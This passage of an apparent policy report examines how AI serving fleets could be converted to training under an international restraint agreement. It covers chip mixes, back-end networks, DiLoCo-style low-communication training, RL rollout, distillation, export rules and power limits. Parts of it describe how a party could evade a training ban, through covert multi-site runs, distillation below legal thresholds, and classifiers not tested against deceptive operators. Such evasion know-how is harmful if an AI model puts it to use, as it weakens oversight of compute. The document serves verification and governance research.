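At Colossus 1, however, 200,000 of the 220,000 chips run at the same speed, because the H200 is an H100 with more memory and no faster arithmetic. If each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, the Mirae mix totals about 250,000 H100e. If every GB200 ran at the speed of an H100, the site would perform like 220,000 H100e, a loss of 12 percent. With twice as many GB200s, the total would match Epoch AI's 300,000 H100e and the loss would be 20 percent. Engineers could reduce the loss by giving the faster chips larger parts of each step, or by running the GB200s on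 a separate job.

A 12 percent loss would lower a utilization of 40 percent to about 35 percent, far above 11 percent. The loss from a slower chip type depends on the proportions of the mix, not the size of the cluster, although Tom's Hardware calls the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. Larger clusters do have more frequent stalls and failures of individual chips, even when all the chips are identical. Poor software or a congested network could account for much of the gap. So could idle time, since Colossus 1 reportedly had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

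xAI also had good commercial reasons to rent the site out. It had a larger cluster for training, and Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, about as much as xAI was losing. The lease is therefore weak evidence that the chips could not train efficiently.

Even at 11 percent utilization, a dangerous amount of capacity would remain. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run at the time. At 16-bit speed, the Mirae mix of chips could complete a run that size in about seven months at 11 percent utilization, or in two months at 40 percent. A government with a mixed fleet would lose some speed, but it could limit the loss by grouping similar chips.

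### The trend toward specialised chips

If inference moves to hardware that cannot train, a smaller share of the world's chips will be convertible to training. IEEE ComSoc lists Groq, SambaNova and the South Korean firm Rebellions among the makers of inference chips, and believes that OpenAI is also moving towards such hardware with a chip called Jalapeño. The consultancy Deloitte expected sales of inference-optimised chips to exceed $50 billion in 2026, a small part of all capital spending on AI, but doubted that the industry would switch to them entirely.

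Aggregator sites say Epoch AI projects that about half of inference computing may run on specialised chips by 2030. The compute, hardware and energy chapters of *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's long-range forecast, contain no such projection. The figure is therefore better treated as a scenario than a forecast, though it is still useful for working out how much such a shift would matter.

Deloitte expected inference to take about two thirds of AI computing in 2026. If that share held and half of it ran on chips that could not train, a third of all capacity could not be converted to training. But total capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the remaining two thirds would reach the original total in about five months. The loss would also be smaller if many of the specialised chips could train to some extent, as Maia can.

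Two other trends favour conversion. General chips are becoming better at inference, which weakens the case for buying other kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. The index behind the first figure also includes memory and communication between chips, and improvements in both help with training.

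Companies also move older training chips to inference, as happened at Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that the typical working life of an Nvidia AI chip is three to six years, so many of the general chips sold in 2025 could still be serving users in 2030 and still be able to train. Unless an agreement required inference-only hardware, these chips would take years to leave service through ordinary replacement.

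## Network links within and between data centers

Copies of a model exchange gradients during training but not while they serve users, so a company could build a serving site with much slower links between its chips. Many serving sites probably have links fast enough for training anyway, because their owners wanted to use them for both training and serving. Where those links are missing, or where the chips are in different cities, newer training methods can cut the traffic a hundredfold or more, though they make training somewhat less efficient.

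### Three layers of links

The fastest links join the chips inside a server or rack. In Nvidia's GB200 rack, they connect 72 chips so closely that software can split a single model across all of them.

The back-end network connects the racks to each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the external capacity of a GB200 rack at 28.8 terabits (3.6 terabytes) per second, from 18 trays with four 400-gigabit ports each.

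The front-end network connects the racks to storage and to users. A rack with one 400-gigabit front-end port on each tray would have a front-end capacity of 7.2 terabits per second, a quarter of its back-end capacity.

| Layer | Traffic in training | Traffic in serving |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | Intermediate results of a model split across chips | The same |
| Back-end, between racks | Gradients | Conversation caches, if one rack reads the prompt and another writes the answer; intermediate results, if one copy of the model spans several racks |
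| Front-end, to storage and users | Training text and saved copies of the model | Requests and answers; the weights, when a rack loads a model |

### The traffic of a 671-billion-weight model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how much data moves between groups of chips during training and serving. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, supervised their project. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, so its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. In every training step, a node, here a group of chips that holds one copy of the model, has to send 1.34 terabytes and receive the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, the node's total traffic averages about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11.

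A node serving the same model only takes in users' text and sends out answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume at most 10,000 tokens per second for each chip and 2 bytes per token, so a node of 72 chips needs about 1.4 million bytes per second. Training needs about 100,000 times as much, and proposals to cap the bandwidth of serving racks rely on this difference.

Both figures assume that one copy of the model fits in a single rack. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, and training this model at 16 bytes per weight takes 10.7 terabytes, so one copy would just about fit. If the copy covered four racks, each rack would hold a quarter of the weights and send a quarter of the gradient. The serving figure leaves out the caches and intermediate results that travel between racks when a company spreads one copy over several of them, and this traffic can far exceed 10^6 bytes per second.

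The gradient of this model is also a useful yardstick for comparing links.

| Link from one node | Capacity | Time to send 1.34 terabytes once |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, all four ports per tray | 28.8 terabits/s | 0.4 seconds |
| GB200 rack, one port per tray | 7.2 terabits/s | 1.5 seconds |
| Threshold for linked machines in the MIRI draft | 25 gigabits/s | 7 minutes |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits/s | 18 minutes |
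| Home internet upload | 60 megabits/s | 50 hours |

The usual averaging method sends the data about twice, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result, so the real times are nearly double. Chips can reduce the delay by sending finished pieces of the gradient while they calculate the rest. Even without this overlap, a 10-second step would grow to only about 11 seconds with all four ports and 13 seconds with one.

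A front-end network with one fast port per tray might therefore support training by itself. The usual obstacle is that many racks share a smaller connection to the rest of the site, so they cannot all send at full speed at once. Over a 10-gigabit line, each step of ordinary training would take more than half an hour, which is too slow to be practical.

### Which serving sites have a back-end network

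There seems to be no public count of how many serving sites have a back-end network, but the way companies use their chips suggests that most large sites do. Research clusters need one, so the 900,000 H100e that OpenAI used for research in late 2025 would require no new cabling. Labs also move rented clusters between research and serving, and cloud companies want to be able to rent the same machines to customers who train models.

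Even a site that only serves models has a reason to link its servers if the models are large. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that serving can spread one copy of a model over dozens or even the low hundreds of chips, which requires fast links between many ordinary eight-chip servers. However, these links may join only small groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could serve text efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

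Serving sites have less need for a back-end network if they use the newest racks. A trillion-weight model in 4-bit form takes up 500 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can hold more than 20 copies, so a site full of these racks could serve users without linking them. The sites most likely to lack a back-end network are those with cheaper GPUs such as the L40, small sites close to users, and future inference-only buildings. But some inference hardware, such as Microsoft's Maia 200, also has strong links.

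### Adding a back-end network

Suppose a site has 100,000 GB200 chips in about 1,400 racks, with network cards that give each chip one 400-gigabit port, but no back-end switches. Epoch AI prices Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch at about $20,000. Each switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 128 such ports. The table compares a standard three-level network that lets every chip send at full speed with a smaller one that uses only one port on each tray.

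| | Full speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Switches | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| Cables | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light | 600,000 | 150,000 |

The switches for the full-speed network would cost about $80 million. Assuming each transceiver costs $500 to $1,000, the transceivers would add $300 million to $600 million. The racks cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's price of $3 million each, so the full-speed network would add 9 to 16 percent to the cost of the racks. The thinner network would add 2 to 4 percent and would still be fast enough for the 671-billion-weight model.

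Nobody appears to have published a measured time for such a retrofit. The nearest evidence is how long companies take to install whole clusters, including the network. CoreWeave takes weeks to three months, and the fastest complete data center in Finke's account took four months. A retrofit skips most of that work. If a crew laid and tested 2,500 cables a day, it would need one month for the thinner network and four months for the full one. One to four months therefore seems a reasonable guess for a large site that already has the parts. Buying 150,000 or more transceivers could take longer than installing them, especially while AI companies compete for the same supply.

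A smaller run needs far fewer parts. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, chose 11 GB200 racks to train a model with 535 billion weights, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. Marin planned to train for about three months and use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the level above which the MIRI draft bans training. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token. Pretraining was expected to end on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

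Those 11 racks hold 792 chips. About 20 switches could connect them at full speed, and a crew could probably install those in days. The lack of a back-end network would therefore do little to stop a party from crossing the draft's threshold. It would be a much bigger obstacle to a frontier training run. At Marin's pace, 11 racks would need about 46 years to reach the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

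### Ordinary training across several sites

A company with chips at several sites can still share gradients after every training step if enough fiber connects the sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby data-center buildings, and that Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Companies link data centers mainly because one site may not have enough electricity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that span regions. Microsoft also plans to link its AI data centers in different regions for large training runs. Under a restraint agreement, these links would remain in place unless the parties agreed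 to remove or restrict them.

Epoch AI analyzed a much more demanding case, in which 4,800 km of fiber would connect 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. Together, the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold 3.7 million GB200-generation chips. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train, 100 times as much as Grok 4.

Adding more text to each training step helps little beyond a certain amount, called the critical batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates a limit of 1.1 billion tokens for this run, so 2,000 trillion tokens take about 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can last at most about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows about 5 percent of that, a quarter of a second, for the exchange between sites.

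A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross 4,800 km of fiber, which leaves most of the quarter second for sending the data. Sending it in that time requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The fiber would still cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The plan makes a big assumption, that engineers have already solved the coordination problems inside each data center. Still, the limit on moving data would hardly constrain a party converting a fleet the size of OpenAI's in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, moving data makes three-month runs inefficient above 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and more than OpenAI's entire fleet could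 have performed in three months at normal utilization.

The 671-billion-weight model is far easier to train across sites. Its gradient is 10.7 terabits, and a single fiber pair in Epoch AI's plan carries 51.2 terabits per second, so two sites could exchange gradients over one pair in about 0.2 seconds. Conversion depends more on whether suitable fiber already runs between the sites. Burying new fiber costs about $53,000 per kilometer, so 100 km would cost only about $5 million, but the permits and digging could take too long for a party in a hurry.

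### How DiLoCo works

Sites without dedicated fiber can exchange data less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known way of doing this in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the method as two nested loops. Several groups of chips, called replicas, start with identical copies of the model. Each replica trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of steps, using an ordinary optimizer. The replicas then merge their results:

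1. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
2. The replicas average these differences. With M replicas, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θ_m), where θ_m stands for the new weights of replica m.
3. A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights. It has momentum, which means that each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.
4. All replicas copy the updated weights and start the next round.

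The 2023 experiments produced much better models with momentum than with plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the replicas can take up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss of quality. This cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold. With 500 steps of 10 seconds each, the 671-billion-weight model would merge every 83 minutes. Sending 1.34 terabytes in that time takes about 2 gigabits per second, compared with roughly 1,000 for sending a gradient at every step.

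Quality falls because the replicas drift apart between merges, and the loss grows with the number of replicas. Epoch AI calculates from the 2025 scaling results that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training with 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computing power as ordinary training.

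A government or cloud company would need far fewer replicas, because each one could be an entire data center. For example, 25 sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus would have about 2 million H100e, close to the estimate for all of China. By the same extrapolation, their effective computing power for training would fall by a factor of about 1.9, to that of a single site with just over 1 million H100e. That is a serious loss, but China would still have the equivalent of a very large training cluster. The extrapolation is from models much smaller than frontier models, so the true factor could be well above or below 1.9.

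### Streaming and decoupled versions

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peaks, because all replicas send all their weights at once. The method in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and merges one fragment at a time while the chips keep training. It also shrinks each transmitted number to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in traffic at 100-fold compared with ordinary training. This is less than DiLoCo's nominal 500-fold reduction, but it also applies to the peaks.

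In both versions, one slow replica still delays the rest. The 2026 system, Decoupled DiLoCo, avoids this delay by having a central program merge fragments from whichever replicas are ready. A replica that has failed or fallen behind incorporates the missed updates later.

The Google team tested Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas on models with up to 9 billion weights, and the results matched ordinary training. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.8 percent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 percent under ordinary training. These results don't rule out the loss that Epoch AI calculated, because a one-third cut in computing power may change such scores by too little to notice.

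*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same kind of connection. In a simulation of eight data centers, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The four-region run is better evidence for conversion than the simulation because it used real sites and bandwidth that many data centers already have. That bandwidth was also well below the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats machines as linked, though the draft's separate rule on joint jobs would still cover the run.

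Two other experiments by the Google team resemble the conditions in a converted serving fleet. In one, four replicas ran continuously and up to twelve more joined temporarily to imitate the daily rise and fall of spare capacity. The run finished in 62 percent of the original time with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80 percent, because it lost more time whenever chips joined or left. In the other experiment, the team mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips whose speeds differed by 18 percent and added random delays. The faster chips did not have to wait, and average scores stayed close to those of a fully synchronized run. A fleet as mixed as Colossus 1 would lose less time with this method than with ordinary training.

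### Covenant-72B

The largest published model trained over the internet with low-communication methods has 72 billion weights. Volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 replicas, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, contributed to each merge. The replicas took 30 steps between merges.

Most of the saving came from compression. A replica divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number it sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. The replica stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes can still build up until they are large enough to send.

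Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet by the company Prime Intellect, reached about 82 percent with a model of only 10 billion weights.

Lidin and colleagues report a download limit of 500 megabits per second, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Each replica downloads the compressed updates of all the others, at about 2 gigabytes each, which would take around ten minutes at that speed. A limit about eight times as high would fit the 70 seconds, so the paper may have confused megabits with megabytes. At the stated speed, the chips would have been training less than two thirds of the time.

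Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, where it got 80.6 percent against Llama's 84.3. These results show that the method can produce a working model of this size, but not how much the method reduces quality, because the two models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same data in an ordinary cluster.

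### How far these results are from the frontier

Measured in total computing, the largest low-communication runs are still about a thousandth the size of Grok 4.

| Run | Weights | Replicas | FLOP | Fraction of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-weight test | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 | 1/17,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 | 5 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
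| Marin (ordinary training in one cluster) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | none | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/185 |

One argument that the gap will close is that developers have not yet combined all the known ways to save bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's developers to train a model eight times as large over the same links. Because a larger model also needs more training text, training it would have taken 64 times as much computing. Overlapping communication with training could multiply that by another four, to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

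The largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued from late 2025, the largest decentralized runs would match frontier runs in size after about five and a half years. The Google team found that its method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger, which favors using it at the frontier. Much of reinforcement learning also needs less demanding network links than pretraining does.

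The gap may remain, partly because the experiments so far have been small. Nobody has published a low-communication run above 10^24 FLOP, and methods that work for 10 or 20 replicas may work less well for hundreds. Each replica in DiLoCo must also hold the whole model, which takes 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, so small groups of chips cannot take part unless the method is changed further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the merges as still heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow or failing machines. Its proposed remedy has so far worked on models with up to about a billion weights.

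Companies with enough money also have little reason to accept these drawbacks, and they continue to build huge clusters. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Prometheus, the gigawatt-scale system behind Meta's Muse models. Epoch AI expects the internet projects to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies will struggle to gather enough chips.

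That last argument is weak when applied to conversion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that train across several of their own clusters and communities that train over the internet. A government or cloud company that wanted to break an agreement would belong to the first group and already have the chips. A ban would also change its incentives. Scher and Thiergart expect that attempts to evade a ban would be covert and might spread a run over many sites, even though developers prefer a few large sites when training is legal.

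A party with a few large campuses would also have an easier technical problem than the volunteers did. It could train normally inside each campus and merge results among perhaps five or ten replicas, which is within the range researchers have tested. They have not tested the method on models or training runs as large as this party's would be. Google has the chips, the links and commercial reasons to try low-communication training at a much larger scale, so better evidence may come from its normal work.

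## Where inference ends and training begins

Reinforcement learning demands less of network links than pretraining does because many of its machines never compute a gradient. They run the model, much as a serving machine does, and other machines use the results to change the weights. A ban on training therefore needs a rule for inference whose output is used in a training run. Existing laws and proposals differ widely in how they treat such inference.

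### The reinforcement learning loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a cycle with five steps:

1. A controller picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each task. Researchers call this step rollout. It is inference, and the model sometimes uses tools along the way.
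3. A grader scores every attempt. The grader can be a program that checks the answer, another model or a person.
4. The training machines compare the attempts at each task, calculate gradients and adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The generating machines receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

The software company JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 model this way. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the company split a cluster of Nvidia H200s into a small group of training machines and a larger group of inference machines. In each cycle, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in total. The trainer compared each attempt's score with the average score of the other 15. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are right, and a right answer scores one point. The difference is then 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 for each right answer and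 0 − 4/15 ≈ −0.27 for each wrong one. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. JetBrains therefore generated about 1.5 times as many attempts as it needed and threw away the groups with identical scores.

This stage can greatly improve a model with little compute. Over 500 cycles, one version of Mellum 2 improved its score on a test of using software tools over several turns from 43.1 to 66.3 percent. The model uses 2.5 billion weights per token, so even if every attempt had reached the maximum length, the run would have taken roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what the MIRI draft allows without a report. Mellum 2 is small, and a frontier model would need far more compute.

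### How much of the work is generation

Generation's share was about half to three quarters in measurements from 2026 (*SRT*; *SortedRL*; *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*; *ROSE*, by Gao, Zhao and colleagues; and the survey by Gholipour and colleagues).

| Source | What the researchers trained | Share of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | A model that gives fairly short answers | 49% |
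| Gholipour and colleagues | The same setup with longer reasoning | 58% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | A model with 1.5 billion weights | At least 50% |
| *SRT* | A model with 1.5 billion weights, average of four algorithms | 65% |
| *SortedRL* | Models that write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt | Up to 70% |
| Gao and colleagues | Models with 8 and 32 billion weights that act in simulated environments | Over 70% |

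Gholipour and colleagues also cite earlier studies with shares of 70 percent, 85 percent and, for very long outputs, over 90 percent. In an extreme case from *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a typical cycle took about 413 seconds, with about 318 for generation, 85 for grading and only 10 for the weight update. But that method trains a small model to suggest ideas to another model, which writes most of the text, so the update takes unusually little compute.

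These are mostly shares of time, and generation's share of the arithmetic is usually smaller. Each token takes two operations per weight to generate and six to train on, so generation makes up 2/8, or 25 percent, of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every attempt once. Discarded attempts raise that share, to 3/9, or 33 percent, at Mellum 2's rate of 1.5 attempts for each one used. In one of Gao and colleagues' training jobs, attempts in a single cycle reached 5.7 times the planned batch. If the trainer used only one batch of them, generation took about 66 percent of that cycle's arithmetic.

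Generation takes longer than its arithmetic suggests, partly because memory speed limits it, as in serving, and partly because the slowest attempts hold up the rest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the attempts finished in the first 30 percent of the generation time. For conversion, each stage's share of the time matters more than its share of the arithmetic, because it indicates how many chip-hours the stage needs.

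Machines that serve users can do much of this work without conversion. Gao and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, ran generation on GPUs that were serving users at the same time. *ModelLess* (2026) likewise treats generation as one of several jobs that can run on borrowed serving chips. The weight updates still need chips with the memory and links for training, but fewer than if the same chips also handled generation. Gholipour and colleagues caution that rollout differs from ordinary serving because the slowest attempts delay every update and the generating machines must calculate almost the same probabilities as the trainer. These problems reduce efficiency or quality, but neither requires a different kind of chip.

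### Synthetic data and distillation

Ordinary inference can also produce material for later training. Synthetic data is text a model writes for this purpose. A developer might ask a model for a million worked solutions, check them automatically, and train on the correct ones. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

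When a student model is trained on text generated by a teacher model, most of the computing can be inference. Suppose a teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token generates a trillion tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion weights on that text, at six operations per weight for each token, takes another 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Inference is then 77 percent of the total, and a limit that counts only the student's training would exclude all of it. With one pass over the text, the ratio of inference to training is the teacher's size divided by three times the student's.

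Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, relays a warning from Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher model above a legal threshold, keep it private, and sell a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. A restraint agreement would forbid training a new teacher of this kind, but developers could still distill from existing models. Plain distillation mostly passes on abilities the teacher already has, so it threatens a ban on stronger models less than reinforcement learning does. The difference shrinks when a developer generates many answers from the teacher and keeps only those that pass a reliable check, because the student then learns from better work than the teacher usually produces.

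### Two American export rules

One detailed attempt to separate training from inference in law was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of export rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rules set conditions under which approved data-center operators could receive advanced chips. Condition 7 barred these operators from training certain advanced models outside a list of favoured countries without permission. It also barred them from renting out machines for such training to companies headquartered outside those countries.

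The condition allowed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. It also left access for inference legal, whether the customer used a ready-made model or rented machines to run one. That access would stay legal unless the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing at home.

For a restraint agreement, 25 percent would be a very large allowance. For a model like Grok 4, it comes to about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, or 125 times the MIRI draft's limit for a new training run. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, so the allowance would have covered large reinforcement learning runs as well. Condition 7 also doesn't specify whether generating attempts for such a run counts as training "in part" or as inference.

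The condition is no longer in effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and its May 2026 guidance still referred to that policy (BIS, 2026). On November 19, 2026, a new interim rule formally rescinded most of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rescinded parts include the export category for model weights that condition 7 used to define which models it covered.

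Before the new rule, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS (2026) announced that the new rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

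Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold. Operators that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

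At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would need about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but more than 50 years to match the computing power used to train Grok 4. The threshold is far below what a frontier run requires. It is based on how much computing power the customer gets, whether they use it to train or serve models, although Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems.

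BIS thereby avoids most of the difficulty of defining training, but it also restricts inference. That may be acceptable for an export rule aimed at particular countries. It would be a much bigger problem under an agreement meant to keep existing AI services running, because almost every large provider of those services would exceed such a threshold.

### Counting only training, or inference as well

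Most thresholds in law and proposals count the FLOP used for training. Under the European Union's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The MIRI draft's limits are lower and stricter, but they too apply to training runs. Ansari points out that such thresholds miss the gains a developer can get at inference, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or generating many answers and choosing the best.

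Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* against building AI that surpasses people in all areas. He proposes initial caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind a model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the rate at which an AI system can run. At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, the second cap equals about 100,000 H100s running one system.

The rate cap would hardly affect normal use. A system that uses 100 billion weights per token could generate 500 million tokens per second before reaching it. Aguirre mainly wants to stop a superintelligence that operates too quickly for people to control, and a speed limit makes sense for that purpose.

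The same cap would do little to limit the production of training material. In a month at the maximum rate, the system in this example could generate about 10^15 tokens, a thousand times as many as the teacher in the distillation example. After 116 days, it would reach Aguirre's cap on total computation, 10^27 operations. That cap is twice the estimated training computation for Grok 4 and a thousand times the MIRI draft's limit. An agreement to stop training at the level of 2025 would need much lower caps on both the rate of computation and the total.

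Aguirre's rules would require developers to report the computation used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Inspectors would then at least know how much inference each developer performs, which they could not learn from a limit on training alone.

| Rule or proposal | Main threshold | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | Not counted |
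| US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | Training of certain advanced models; fine-tuning above 25% of the original training | Allowed |
| US rule of November 2026 | Computing power of about 760 H100s for covered foreign companies | Counted like training, with an exception for recommender systems |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP of training | Existing models may run under monitoring |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second | Capped by speed |

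### Whether the distinction can still support a rule

Ansari, whose April 2026 paper assesses 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation. Developers can increase a model's abilities with more inference, and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. Software can currently distinguish training from inference by the demands each places on the hardware, but Ansari expects this to become harder as the two grow more alike.

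Other evidence suggests that regulators can still measure and enforce limits. Aguirre argues that computing power is easy to count and audit because only a few companies make the necessary chips, and that these could carry built-in meters for both training and inference. Ansari himself reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically measured the classifiers' accuracy against an operator trying to deceive them.

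The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different facts. Calculating gradients and generating text are different work for a chip, and inspectors can try to detect that difference. But the calculation can be exactly the same whether the text is for a customer or a grader. The only difference is how the text is used later, which chip measurements don't show. A limit on weight updates can therefore remain enforceable while covering a shrinking share of the work that makes models stronger.

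Negotiators could count the compute used to generate training data towards a training run's total. This would raise the count for Mellum 2 by half, from six operations per weight per token to nine, and the count in the distillation example more than fourfold, from 6 × 10^22 to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers would then have to record which models generated their training data and how much generated text they discarded, and inspectors would need a way to check those records.

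## Power delivery and cooling

A serving site with suitable chips and links may still lack the electricity or cooling for a large training run. Training pushes almost every chip close to its maximum power at the same time, while chips that serve users peak at different times. An operator who expects only inference can therefore install more servers than the site could power at full draw. To train on such a site, a party would have to slow the chips or switch some off.

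### From the grid to the chip

A substation takes high-voltage electricity from the grid and lowers its voltage for the site. The current then flows through a series of switchboards and panels, each supplying fewer racks than the one before. Cables or solid metal conductors called busbars carry it to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the direct current that servers use. If the grid fails, batteries keep the machines running until generators start.

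*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips. Each main switchboard can carry about 3 MW, of which Meta plans 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling. Each panel at the lowest level can carry 197.5 kilowatts (kW), enough for four racks at Meta's budget of 49.2 kW per rack.

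Because every level has its own limit, a site can have spare power overall but none in a particular row. At the Meta site, the main switchboards had an average of 160 kW to spare, but 13 percent of them had less than 50 kW. This imbalance left 5 to 10 percent of the power unused. A training job that runs every chip at the same speed can run only as fast as the most heavily loaded switchboard allows.

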